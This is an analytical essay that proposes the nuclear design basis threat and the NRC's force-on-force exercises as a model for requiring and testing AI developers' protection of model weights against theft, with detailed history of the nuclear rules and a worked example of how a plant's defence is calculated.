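# Nuclear Design Basis Threats and Force-on-Force Exercises as a Model for Testing AI Developers' Security

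## The nuclear rule and the question for AI developers

A design basis threat (DBT) is a regulator's description of the attackers that a nuclear facility must be able to withstand. It specifies their number, skills, weapons and tactics, and how much help they have from someone inside. The term comes from engineering. A reactor's designers first decide the size of earthquake or flood that the building must survive, which they call the design basis, and then design the building to meet it. A DBT sets the same kind of requirement for fences, alarms and guards. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear facilities, sets the DBT, and the company that holds the licence (the licensee) must provide a defence that matches it. Every three years, in what is called a force-on-force exercise, a trained team plays the attackers described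 in the DBT and mounts a mock attack on the working plant.

Researchers who study the security of AI companies have developed a similar idea. An advanced AI system is, for practical purposes, a set of very large files that a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service might want to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection for those files, each meant to stop a particular class of attacker. A nuclear inspector would probably ask who has to meet these levels and who checks that they do.

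### What the NRC requires

The NRC has run force-on-force exercises at commercial power plants since 1991, and its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* gives their history. Before September 2001, each site had an exercise about every eight years, and the operator often drew the attacking team from its own guards, guards from other plants and police officers. After the September 11 attacks, the NRC wrote a tougher DBT and began to train mock attackers to its own standards. It had the redesigned programme fully in place by late 2004, with a visit to each site every three years.

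Congress put the three-year cycle into law in 2005. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper, quotes the provision, section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act. The section requires the Commission to hold security evaluations at least once every three years, to include exercises that simulate the DBT "to the maximum extent practicable", and to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the result. Because the plant is still operating during an exercise, the licensee gets advance notice and fields two sets of guards, one to fight the mock attackers and one to go on protecting the plant from real ones. The mock attackers try to reach and destroy key equipment, and the defenders try to stop them.

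The nuclear model is changing. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), an April 2026 memorandum, records the Commission's decision that the NRC will stop staging the mock attacks itself after the current three-year cycle, which began in January 2026, and will instead observe attacks that licensees conduct. Two months later, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed a much wider rewrite of the agency's security rules to cut what it regards as unnecessary burden, with estimated net savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate. The proposed rules are still built around the two DBTs, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that owners could dramatically weaken their protection under them. So "the nuclear model" could mean the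 system that Congress and the NRC built after 2001 or the lighter one that the NRC is now moving towards. The two differ in who runs the test, which matters a good deal for AI.

### Sabotage, theft and a copied file

The NRC's *Threat Assessment* page describes two DBTs, one for an attacker who wants to commit radiological sabotage and one for an attacker who wants to steal or divert material usable in a nuclear weapon. The sabotage DBT applies to power reactors, and the theft DBT applies to a small group of fuel facilities that hold such material (the NRC's Category I).

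A saboteur succeeds by doing enough damage to cause a release of radiation, and does not need to get out again. A thief has to get in, take something and leave with it, which gives the guards another chance to stop the theft on the way out. But if the thief escapes, the harm happens later and elsewhere, and the guards can do nothing about it.

Stealing an AI model is comparable to the theft covered by the nuclear rule. A modern AI model is a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic that uses numbers called model weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The developer finds these numbers through expensive training on vast amounts of data. After training, the weights are stored in ordinary files. Someone who copies the files and has suitable software and enough computer chips can run the model without paying to train it.

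That person can also run the model without the developer's safeguards. The filters that screen questions and answers, the checks on who holds an account, and the staff monitoring for signs of misuse all rely on the developer's own machines and are not part of the stolen weights. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon. A thief can remove those refusals with a little more training, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. This is why RAND wrote that a thief would gain the "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

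The match with nuclear theft is closer than the match with sabotage, but it isn't exact. A nuclear facility's accountants can in principle discover that uranium is missing, but a stock-take wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a developer's weights, because the developer would still have them. The thief can also make more copies. Police might recover a stolen canister, but recovering a file means little if nobody knows how many others exist. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of earlier scholarship, Hatz (2025) relays a related point from Sastry and colleagues, that the spread of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. These differences make it more important to stop the file on its way out, since so little can be done afterwards.

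There is a second awkwardness. Most of what the NRC publishes about force-on-force exercises concerns reactors, and therefore sabotage. The fuel facilities that face the theft threat come under separate oversight, and NRC staff note that the scale on which the agency grades security failures at reactors does not apply to them. People who want lessons for AI thus have the better public record for the half of the system that resembles their problem less. (Sabotage of AI is a real worry too, since an intruder might corrupt a model or its training data instead of copying it. But RAND wrote its levels around the theft of weights.)

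### Why not leave it to the developer?

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out and then disputes the argument that AI developers can be expected to guard their model weights well out of self-interest. The argument is that the weights are worth a great deal to the company that trained them, that developers have intellectual property and reputations to protect, and that many also have the money and expertise to do it.

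The developer, however, counts only its own losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion, for example through cyberattacks that the thief carries out with the stolen model. A new security measure would lower the chance of theft by five percentage points. That reduction is worth 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, to the developer, and 5% of $21 billion, or $1.05 billion, to everyone together, including the developer. If the measure costs $200 million, even a careful developer acting in good faith has no commercial reason to buy it, though the rest of the world would be much better off if it did.

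Mitch and colleagues attribute the regulation of nuclear reactors and chemical plants to the same gap, since a breach there can hurt outsiders more than the owner. They add that strong security slows research, so a developer that suspects its rivals of skimping has a reason to skimp too. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible view in *AI Security Priorities*, which draws on more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. They argue that some protections go beyond what a company can justify commercially and that no company can handle hostile states alone. Three of them, as the paper discloses, work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations. One of the three, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote the RAND report on weights.

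The strength of the argument depends on the $20 billion figure for losses to outsiders. Everybody accepts that an attack on a nuclear plant could do enormous damage to people outside the fence. Mitch and colleagues concede that there is little precedent for a security lapse at a private AI company causing harm on that scale. Someone who puts the outside loss at $1 billion instead will value the measure at $100 million in all, and will conclude that the developer was right not to buy it. Economic logic gives us reason to think underinvestment is likely wherever outsiders bear a large part of the loss, but we can't use it to work out how large that part is.

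### The four parts of the system

The nuclear system has four parts: a prescribed attacker (the DBT), a duty on the licensee to withstand that attacker as a condition of doing business, a live test of whether the defence works when people attack it (the force-on-force exercise), and consequences for failure.

These parts are worth distinguishing because a system can have some without the others. A prescribed attacker alone gives a company a standard to plan against, but the company can still decide to do nothing. With a duty added, the company must produce a security plan, but a plan that is excellent on paper may fail in the first ten minutes of an attack, so an exercise is needed to test it.

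The consequences of failing a nuclear exercise are fairly mild. Under the practice NRC staff described in February 2026, inspectors labelled each exercise effective, ineffective or indeterminate. An ineffective exercise counted as a failure of the plant's protective strategy, but it led to a finding in the lowest grade, "very low safety significance", and an obligation to correct the weakness. The Commission has since agreed to recast the outcomes in terms of learning and correction. Still, the NRC grants the plant's licence, and a licensee that declined to fix its defences would risk losing it.

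RAND's levels give AI developers a version of the prescribed attacker, but RAND offered the framework as a shared language for developers and policymakers, and it is not binding. Developers also have a weak version of the duty. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found that all the developers it studied had promised to secure their weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as their models became more dangerous. These promises are voluntary, and Mitch and colleagues point out that they have no legal force.

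The live test and the consequences are harder to find. Developers hire red teams, people authorised to attack an organisation to test its defences, but the developer then chooses its own examiner. The United States also has no obvious counterpart to the NRC that could run the tests instead. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026) describes the Commerce Department division that assesses new AI systems as tiny, with $10 million a year and no permanent leader. That division assesses the safety of AI products, which is a different task from trying to break into the companies that make them.

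The question is whether AI security levels can be given three things they lack: a duty to meet them, a live mock attack to check whether developers do, and some consequence for a developer that fails. The answer depends on institutions as much as on technology. It also depends partly on what a mock attack can show, because one on a fenced site with a known number of gates may prove something that one on a computer network cannot.

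### Who has made the comparison

No public proposal appears to recommend a design basis threat for AI developers under that name, or a force-on-force exercise modelled on the NRC's. This is a little surprising, because people often compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz found 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about governing AI. Most of the themes in her review come from diplomacy and strategy: the failed 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control, arms-control treaties, deterrence, and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A smaller and newer group draws on domestic regulation, including the NRC, for ideas such as a single oversight body, liability rules, and a requirement that developers show in advance that their risks are below a set threshold. Hatz describes no work that borrows the design basis threat or the force-on-force exercise. Her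 review is only moderate evidence that no such work existed, because her search terms (such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace") would tend to miss a paper about physical security.

Other writers have borrowed single pieces of the nuclear system. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, borrows its incident reporting, along with similar practices in aviation and the life sciences. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion piece, recommends a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American plant operators founded in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to improve one another's safety. David Robinson, who formerly led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, wants AI companies to have the "layers of redundancy" found in power plants, according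 to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows hazard categories and resident examiners. Mitch and colleagues come closest to the live test, since their case studies include nuclear regulation and one of the schemes they sketch includes independent penetration testing by the government.

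Much of this borrowing is from nuclear safety, which deals with accidents, whereas the DBT belongs to nuclear security, which deals with attackers. A precaution against accidents may not stop an attacker. A second cooling pump protects against the chance failure of the first, but an attacker who has studied the plant will plan to disable both. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) takes the principle of several independent layers of defence from reactor safety, but warns against copying the nuclear version directly, partly because AI systems can fail in many more ways than reactors do. A thief trying to steal the weights also has many possible routes, and will choose the one that the developer has neglected.

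## How the regulator writes the attacker profile

The NRC bases the DBT on past attacks, most of them far from any nuclear plant. It gathers no intelligence itself, so its analysts read what the FBI, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and other bodies send them. They identify the capabilities that terrorists and criminals have demonstrated and recommend which ones a plant should have to withstand. Outsiders comment on a draft, and the commissioners who head the agency vote on it. The staff then keep checking the result against new intelligence.

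### From intelligence to a vote

*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is probably the best public account of these steps. GAO audits federal agencies for Congress. Its auditors examined how the NRC had arrived at the tougher DBT of April 2003 and interviewed three of the four commissioners who were serving at the time.

The NRC's analysts started with reports and databases on terrorist activity worldwide. They had developed a screening tool to make their judgements more consistent, and they used it to decide which "adversary characteristics" (capabilities such as a type of weapon or a size of vehicle bomb) belonged in the DBT. They also consulted the Department of Energy, which has a DBT for its own sites, and took comments on a draft from state governments and the nuclear industry.

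Even setting the number of attackers takes a good deal of judgement. The analysts looked at how large terrorist cells usually are. September 11 was a hard case because several cells struck on the same morning, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reasoned that cells working together would not necessarily all attack one plant. Members of the public later objected that plants should have to face a number comparable to the 19 hijackers who took part. In *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that explains the current rule, the NRC answered that one official report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. On the first count a target faced four or five attackers, and on the second the attack involved 19. The NRC wrote that a "significant statistical analysis" had helped it settle its own number, which it does not publish.

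The commissioners then decide what to adopt. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (Holt and Andrews, 2012), a history written for Congress, quotes the NRC's description of the 2003 profile as "the largest reasonable threat" that a regulated private guard force should have to defend against. Because the profile is limited to a "reasonable" threat, the DBT is smaller than the worst attack anyone can imagine, and it may be smaller than the worst attack the analysts think plausible.

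GAO reported in 2006 that the NRC held reviews twice a year. The NRC's *Threat Assessment* page describes a yearly report to the commissioners, with an immediate warning if new intelligence casts doubt on the DBT between reports.

### The dispute over industry influence

GAO called the 2003 process "generally logical and well defined" and found that the number of attackers broadly matched the analysts' first recommendation, but the list of weapons did not. Some weapons were removed after the analysts met with the industry, which had objected that certain items would cost too much to defend against, or that only an enemy state would use them and defending against enemy states is the government's job. Separately, the commissioners left out two weapons that the analysts had concluded an attacker could plausibly use against an American plant.

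NRC officials told GAO that the analysts had changed their minds after further study of the intelligence and of what defences it was reasonable to require, not because of the industry's objections. GAO did not say this was false. It criticised the NRC for having the same people assess the threat and collect the industry's comments on it, which "created the appearance" that the industry had a say in how dangerous the attacker should be. An outsider could not have told whether evidence or industry pressure had changed the analysts' minds.

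Danielle Brian of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, telling Congress that GAO's report detailed the "inappropriate influence" of the industry on the NRC. I would make a weaker claim, as GAO did. The record shows that the industry objected and that weapons then came off the list, but it doesn't establish whether the objections caused the removals.

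GAO made two recommendations about the process. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with them in its formal comments, but it did act on the first. According to GAO's later follow-up, the threat analysts now give senior managers their initial assessment before taking any part in collecting feedback, and a different branch of the agency evaluates the industry's feedback.

GAO's second recommendation was that the commissioners write down their criteria, which might include cost, for deciding what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to stop. NRC officials objected that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. That is true, but it hardly answers GAO, which accepted that commissioners may weigh what is reasonable and objected only that nobody could review how they had done so.

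Anyone who wrote a DBT for AI developers would face the same problem. The developers know more than any regulator about which attacks they could afford to stop, so a sensible regulator would consult them. But they would also save money if the regulator specified a weaker attacker. One remedy is for the regulator to keep two lists, one of what real attackers can do and one of what a company must withstand, and to record why it left any item on the first list off the second.

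### What the rule publishes and what it withholds

The public part of the DBT is in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 73.1. For sabotage, it lists:

- An external assault by force, stealth or deception. The attackers may come as one group, as several groups or as individuals, through one entry point or several. They are well trained and armed, know which equipment matters, and are willing to kill or be killed.
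- An insider, who may take an active part or only pass on information.
- A bomb in a land vehicle, which the attackers may combine with an assault.
- A bomb in a boat or other water vehicle, again alone or with an assault.
- A cyber attack, for which a separate NRC rule sets out what plants must do.

The theft DBT for fuel facilities describes much the same attackers with a different aim. Both DBTs describe the kinds of attack but give very little information about their size. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the number of attackers, the exact weapons and the size of the vehicle bomb in separate "adversary characteristics documents", which it shows only to people with clearance and a need to know.

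The NRC states in its notice that the documents contain "classified or Safeguards Information", so it is only partly right to call those details classified, as Holt and Andrews and many others do. Safeguards Information is a separate legal category for security details about nuclear facilities that are not classified but that the holder must still keep from the public. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC calls it "sensitive unclassified information" but admits that it has historically expected people to treat it more like classified information.

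The people who defend a nuclear plant work for a private company, and they can't prepare for an attacker whose description they aren't allowed to read. The safeguards information category lets the NRC share that description with them without putting everything into the national classification system. Handling the information is still inconvenient, because existing rules require a company to process it on a stand-alone computer. The 2026 proposal would let authorised staff view it over a network, provided they can't save a copy on an unapproved machine. An AI regulator would need a similar category, because many of the engineers who protect model weights are unlikely to hold a government clearance.

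The NRC can revise the withheld documents without changing 10 CFR 73.1, as long as the new details stay within the scope of the published wording. The attacker profile could therefore become stronger or weaker while the regulation stayed the same for years, and the public would not know which. In 2007 the NRC widened the scope of the published wording. The old text described the attackers' weapons with the phrase "up to and including", which suggests a ceiling, while the new text has only "including".

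### How the profile has changed

The NRC wrote its first DBT for power plants in the late 1970s and has reviewed the threat regularly since 1979. The profile did not include a vehicle bomb until 1994, although a truck bomb had killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in 1983. The NRC added it after two events in 1993: terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with a van, and an intruder drove a vehicle onto the site of a nuclear plant.

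The next large change followed September 11. On 29 April 2003 the NRC ordered plants to defend against more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a bigger vehicle bomb, and gave them until October 2004 to comply. Plants hired guards, put up barriers, checked vehicles further from the buildings and screened employees more closely. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, estimated that all security improvements since September 2001 had cost over $1.2 billion, according to GAO, or roughly $18 million for each of the 65 sites then operating.

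Such orders bind only the companies that receive them, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to go through public rulemaking to turn the new profile into a general rule. In 2005 Congress told it to do so and to consider twelve factors, including attacks by several coordinated teams, help from several employees at once, suicide attacks, threats from water and air, and large explosive devices. The NRC received 919 comments on its draft. Some commenters accused it of ignoring factors on the list, and it replied that Congress had required it only to consider them. The final rule, which took effect in April 2007, covered multiple groups, suicide attackers, inside help, waterborne attack and, for the first time, cyber attack.

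The NRC left aircraft attacks out of the DBT. A citizens' organisation, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had petitioned for steel shields around reactors that could stop a jumbo jet, but the NRC held that airport and airline security, and if necessary the military, were the better protection. The decision follows from the purpose of a DBT, since a plant's own guards can't do much about an airliner, though many people found it hard to accept in a rule prompted by September 11. In 2009 the NRC addressed the danger separately by requiring designers of new reactors to show that the plant would survive a crash without a large radioactive release. It is now moving to end that requirement, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026).

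In January 2009 the NRC's staff asked the commissioners to add to the capabilities of the attackers in the secret part of the DBT. Holt and Andrews, relying on news reports, write that the proposal failed on a 2–2 vote, with one seat vacant. The chairman said afterwards that the commissioners might reconsider it once a study by several agencies was complete. Critics complained that the profile omitted weapons that terrorists were known to use, such as rocket-propelled grenades. Both of the big revisions came after attacks on American soil, while this proposal failed with no recent attack behind it. That may be a coincidence, but if the profile changes mainly after attacks, it will tend to be based on the most recent attackers.

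The NRC's latest proposal, from June 2026, carries out a May 2025 order in which President Trump told the agency to make its reactor security rules "responsive to credible risks". It would keep the list of attackers in 10 CFR 73.1 but change who has to withstand them and how. Operators of some spent fuel stores outside an operating reactor's protected area could opt out of the DBT altogether. A reactor would be exempt from most of the physical security rule if its owner could show that the DBT's attackers couldn't cause a large release even with nobody there to stop them. New designs are more likely to qualify than existing ones. At other plants, the proposal would remove the fixed minimum of ten armed responders and require "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of "high assurance". The NRC maintains that the two phrases mean the same thing in practice.

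The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the proposal as a move away from "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that it was clearly meant to save reactor owners money. The dispute is over which risks are credible, and neither statement does much to settle it. GAO wanted the commissioners to explain a similar judgement twenty years ago. The NRC took comments until 27 July 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final rule.

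### Weapons sites and other countries

The Department of Energy writes a separate profile for the sites where the United States builds and stores nuclear weapons. It is generally understood to be stricter than the NRC's, as one would expect, since a thief might steal a weapon or the material for one, and since the government pays for the guards and doesn't have to consider what a private company can afford. The details of this profile are also secret, so outsiders can't tell how much stricter it is.

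The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes nuclear security, publishes guidance on how a government should write a DBT but leaves the contents to each government. The steps are similar to the NRC's. Officials assess the threat, screen out adversaries who lack the motive or the means, list the attributes of the rest, and adjust the list for policy reasons such as cost. The IAEA also expects the state to take responsibility for threats beyond the DBT. The guidance therefore openly treats the difficult decision not to ask operators to stop a plausible attacker as a normal part of the process.

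### Why the profile has no probability in it

Engineers who study reactor accidents use records of how often pumps and valves fail to estimate how often several would fail together. A regulator might try to treat attacks the same way, by multiplying the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by the harm it would do. It could then require any security measure that was worth more than it cost.

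Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage, and that a new barrier would cut an attacker's chance of success from 50% to 10%. One analyst puts the chance of an attack in any year at 1 in 1,000, which makes the barrier worth $40 million a year. Another puts it at 1 in 100,000, which makes the barrier worth $400,000 a year. If the barrier costs $5 million a year, only the first analyst would buy it. There have been too few attacks on nuclear plants for us to know who is right. Intelligence doesn't help much either. In 2006 officials told GAO that there was a general credible threat to American plants but that they knew of no specific plan to attack one, which is hard to turn into a probability.

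Even with more data, the chance of an attack would be hard to estimate because it depends partly on the defences. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker may well pick the weakest plant. If good security has kept attackers away, a plant might look safe enough to relax its security.

A fixed profile avoids disputes over how likely an attack is by assuming that one happens. The licensee then only has to work out whether its defences would stop that particular team, which it can plan and budget for. Inspectors can also test those defences with a mock attack, which requires a set number of people and specific equipment, not just an estimate of probability.

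The drawback is that the regulator no longer learns whether the security is worth the money. The plant in the example has to buy the $5 million barrier if it can't stop the DBT's attackers without it, even if the second analyst was right. Plants also get no credit for exceeding the requirement. A plant that could hold out against a team twice the size of the one in the DBT meets the requirement, but so does a plant that would lose if the team had one more attacker.

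A fixed profile still depends on judgements about probability. The NRC was judging likelihood when it decided that several terrorist cells would not necessarily converge on one plant, and so were the analysts who thought an attacker could plausibly use a weapon that the commissioners then left out. A handful of officials make these judgements once, for every plant, and don't have to say how unlikely an attack must be before they leave it out.

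## How a plant's defence is calculated and attacked in an exercise

A separate regulation, 10 CFR 73.55, requires plants to withstand the DBT. This regulation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, obliges a reactor's licensee to run a security programme that provides "high assurance" against unreasonable risk to the public. The programme must protect the plant against the sabotage DBT and prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The plant must also be able, at all times, to "detect, assess, interdict, and neutralize" the attackers, which means its guards must notice an intrusion, work out whether the alarm is real, get in the attackers' way and then defeat them.

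The regulation doesn't put a number on "high assurance". Since a 2016 decision about the force-on-force programme, the NRC has held that "high assurance" means the same as "reasonable assurance". The commissioners also said in that decision that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. A plant can therefore comply without being certain to defeat an attack. Engineers estimate how likely its defence is to succeed, and mock attackers then test that defence.

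### Target sets

A reactor has backups for most of its important equipment, so attackers usually have to destroy a particular combination of items to achieve much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* defines a target set as the minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause significant core damage, or drain the spent fuel pool and expose the fuel. The definition includes operator actions because a person who can start a backup by hand may matter as much as the backup itself.

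Suppose a plant can cool its core with either component A or component B, and both need component C. Attackers can succeed by destroying C alone, or by destroying A and B together, so this plant has two target sets. A, B and C together don't form a third, because the attackers never need to destroy all three. The guards only have to protect one component from each set. If they protect C and A, the core stays cool even if B is destroyed. A licensee that knows this can concentrate its guards and barriers on two places.

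The defence depends on this list, because guards who hold every position in the plan may still fail to protect the core if the engineers overlooked a target set. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires licensees to document how they identified their target sets, to consider cyber attacks when they do so, and to check the list when they change the equipment on it. NRC inspectors also review the list. They are allotted about nine hours for this every three years, compared with 393 hours for a force-on-force inspection, according to February 2026 staff figures in the NRC's paper.

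The June 2026 proposal would let plants work from a shorter list of the NRC's "achievable" target sets. A set would count only if the DBT's attackers could destroy it, if the plant's staff couldn't make up for the loss in time, and if the loss would lead irreversibly to a release of radiation above a set dose. At present a plant fails if the attackers can wreck the core, even if the building around it would keep the radiation in. A plant that adopted the new approach would fail only if too much radiation got out. If its case for having no achievable target sets depended on guards or operators, it would have to keep those measures but could narrow the rest of its security programme. *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), announced in July, postponed that month's deadline for comments.

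### Detection, delay and response

Attackers have to cross three areas to reach a target set. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control* describes an outer area with little visible security, a fenced "protected area" with armed guards, and a locked and alarmed "vital area" that holds the reactor, the control room and the safety equipment. Under 10 CFR 73.55, access to vital equipment must normally require passing through at least two physical barriers. A locked door is meant to delay attackers while the guards get into position, since a determined team with the right tools will eventually get through it.

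Security engineers usually summarise a defence in one formula:

**System effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation**

Interruption means enough guards confront the attackers before they finish, and neutralisation means the guards then defeat them. The probability of neutralisation is conditional on interruption, so the system's effectiveness is the product of the two probabilities. If the guards have a 0.9 chance of interrupting an attack and a 0.85 chance of winning once they have done so, the effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765. In 1,000 such attacks, the guards would on average fail to interrupt 100 and lose the fight in another 135.

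The product cannot exceed the lower of the two probabilities. This plant would reach only 0.85 with perfect alarms and only 0.9 with unbeatable guards.

The 0.9 comes from a timeline. In an invented example, the attackers need ten minutes to get from the fence to the end of their task. The guards need six minutes from the first alarm, one to check the camera picture and five to take up their positions.

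| Stage of the attack | Time it takes | Time left when it begins | Chance of an alarm as it begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 80% |
| Open ground | 1 minute | 9 minutes | None |
| Outer door | 3 minutes | 8 minutes | 50% |
| Inner door | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 99% |
| Destroying the equipment | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | None |

An alarm at the fence gives the guards ten minutes before the attackers finish, and an alarm at the outer door gives them eight, so they arrive in time in either case. An alarm at the inner door gives them five minutes, one less than they need, so the chance of interruption depends only on the first two alarms. The chance that both miss the attackers is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, which gives a 0.9 chance of interruption. The inner door's sensor is the best in the building and raises the chance of detection to 99.9%, but its alarm comes too late to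 help the guards interrupt the attack.

The timeline also tells the licensee where to spend money. If a stronger inner door took the attackers two minutes longer to open, an alarm there would leave seven minutes, the third sensor would start to count, and the system's effectiveness would rise to about 0.85. Guards who could respond in four minutes would achieve the same. Two extra minutes at the fence would achieve nothing, because the attackers would have used them up before they reached the inner door. (A plant that relied on police from the nearest town would have a much longer response time, and would need a lot more delay to match.)

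The calculation has some weak points. Multiplying the two chances of a miss assumes that the sensors fail independently, but an insider who could switch off both would reduce the probability of interruption to zero. The result also applies to only one route. If a plant scores 0.95 on four routes and 0.5 on a fifth, the average is 0.86, but attackers who have studied the plant will take the fifth. The two probabilities also aren't equally reliable. Engineers can set off a sensor hundreds of times, or time people breaking through a sample door, but they estimate the chance of winning a gunfight largely from simulations and judgement. A mock attack is probably the closest they can get to measuring it.

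The formula also works for theft, except that the guards have until the thief leaves with the material to stop the theft. When someone copies a file, the deadline is when the last of the data leaves the developer's network. An alarm after that comes too late, like an alarm on the inner door.

### Preparing the mock attack

Section 170D, which Congress added through the Energy Policy Act of 2005, requires the NRC to conduct its evaluation at least every three years. Licensees must also run exercises every year, with their own staff in charge.

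The fullest public account of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspection is *Additional Background on NRC's Force-on-Force Program*, which NRC staff wrote for the commissioners in early 2026. The procedure described below is the one used until April 2026, when the commissioners changed parts of it.

The plant knew in advance when the inspectors would come, so an exercise couldn't show whether the guards would be alert on an ordinary night.

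The inspectors prepared in their offices and then spent a first week, called planning week, at the plant. They toured the site, read the licensee's written plan for defending it, counted the defenders and noted their positions. They also held table-top drills, in which they tried out attacks on a mock-up of the plant and discussed how local police and other outside agencies would respond. These drills cost little and showed the inspectors where the defence might be weak. The inspectors then wrote scenarios to exploit those possible weaknesses, each directed at a chosen target set, with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command.

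The mock attackers turned each scenario into a detailed plan. Once the inspectors had approved the plan, they gave it to the licensee, which used it to draw up a schedule of events and a list of each exercise controller's actions. Some of the licensee's staff therefore knew the plan before the attack, and the exercise would have been a poor test if they had told the guards taking part.

The exercise took place two weeks after planning week (three weeks from 2027, after comments from outside the agency). The attackers used the time to rehearse. The licensee could use it to object that a scenario was unrealistic, went beyond the DBT or lacked detail. The right to object gave the licensee a fair chance to correct mistakes, but also let it bargain for an easier attack, and NRC staff later complained of disputes over scenarios.

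### The mock attack

The exercise took place in the second week on site. To win, the attackers had to reach every item in the target set and pretend to destroy it.

The nuclear industry manages the attacking teams. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used two, one run by the Nuclear Energy Institute and the other by Entergy and NextEra, which own nuclear plants. Since 2019 other licensees have been free to propose their own teams for the NRC's approval. Attackers who work for the industry may not try very hard to embarrass it. The NRC tries to prevent this by setting standards for the attackers' skills and fitness, and by having the military advisers judge their performance independently. *Protecting Our Nation*, an NRC brochure from about 2013, described that performance as exceptional and reported no instance of a possible conflict of interest, but the NRC was describing its own programme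 and had every reason to think well of it.

Both sides carried weapons that fired blanks and used laser equipment that the US military developed for training. When someone fired a blank, the weapon also fired a laser, and sensors on the other side's clothing registered a hit. The NRC supplied the equipment, which technicians maintained to a Department of Energy standard. NRC staff had considered letting licensees use their own, but found that licensees' equipment varied too much in safety and capability, and the industry preferred the NRC's. The participants also simulated explosives.

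Lasers can't simulate everything, and an armed mock attack on a working nuclear plant is inherently risky, so a separate group of controllers watched both the players and the guards on real duty. The controllers could call time-outs, and serious mistakes by them could spoil the result.

Until 2014 the NRC ran three mock attacks at each inspection. It then cut the number to two and added a separate inspection at which it observed an exercise run by the licensee. In January 2026 it cut its own mock attacks to one and kept the observed exercise. A month later its staff asked to return to two mock attacks and drop the observed exercise. According to the NRC's paper, the staff pointed out that a single attack may end quickly, involve only a few of the guards or test only one narrow approach. Some in the industry called the request a step backwards, and the commissioners kept the number at one.

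The earlier example shows roughly how much less likely the NRC is to expose a weakness with fewer attacks. A plant with an effectiveness of 0.765 would fail to stop at least one of three mock attacks 55% of the time, at least one of two 41% of the time, and a single attack 24% of the time, if each attack was as hard as the one in the calculation and the results were independent. With only one attack, the plant would therefore go three years without a visible failure about three times out of four. The observed exercise is a second chance to find the weakness, but the licensee controls far more of it.

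After the attack, the licensee's staff held a debriefing and criticised their own performance. The inspectors evaluated the debriefing as well as the fight, and checked that the licensee had entered each weakness into the system it uses to track repairs and corrections.

### Scoring and correction

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used four outcomes in 2025. Suppose that the inspectors had chosen A and B as the target set:

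- In an effective exercise, the guards stopped the attackers before they destroyed either item.
- In a marginal exercise, the attackers destroyed A, but the guards saved B.
- In an ineffective exercise, the attackers destroyed both.
- In an indeterminate exercise, something distorted events so badly that nobody could tell how the defence had done.

Guards who beat the attackers still got an indeterminate result if they used methods that appeared in neither the plant's plan nor their training. The NRC was testing whether the plan worked, and different guards on another night might not have thought of the same methods.

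If the exercise revealed a serious weakness, the licensee had to review it promptly, without waiting for the inspection report. Where appropriate, it also had to put a compensatory measure in place, such as an extra guard at a vulnerable door, while it worked out a lasting repair. The 2013 brochure said the licensee would correct any potentially significant finding before the inspectors left the plant. The newer wording is more cautious, perhaps because a new barrier takes more than a week to build.

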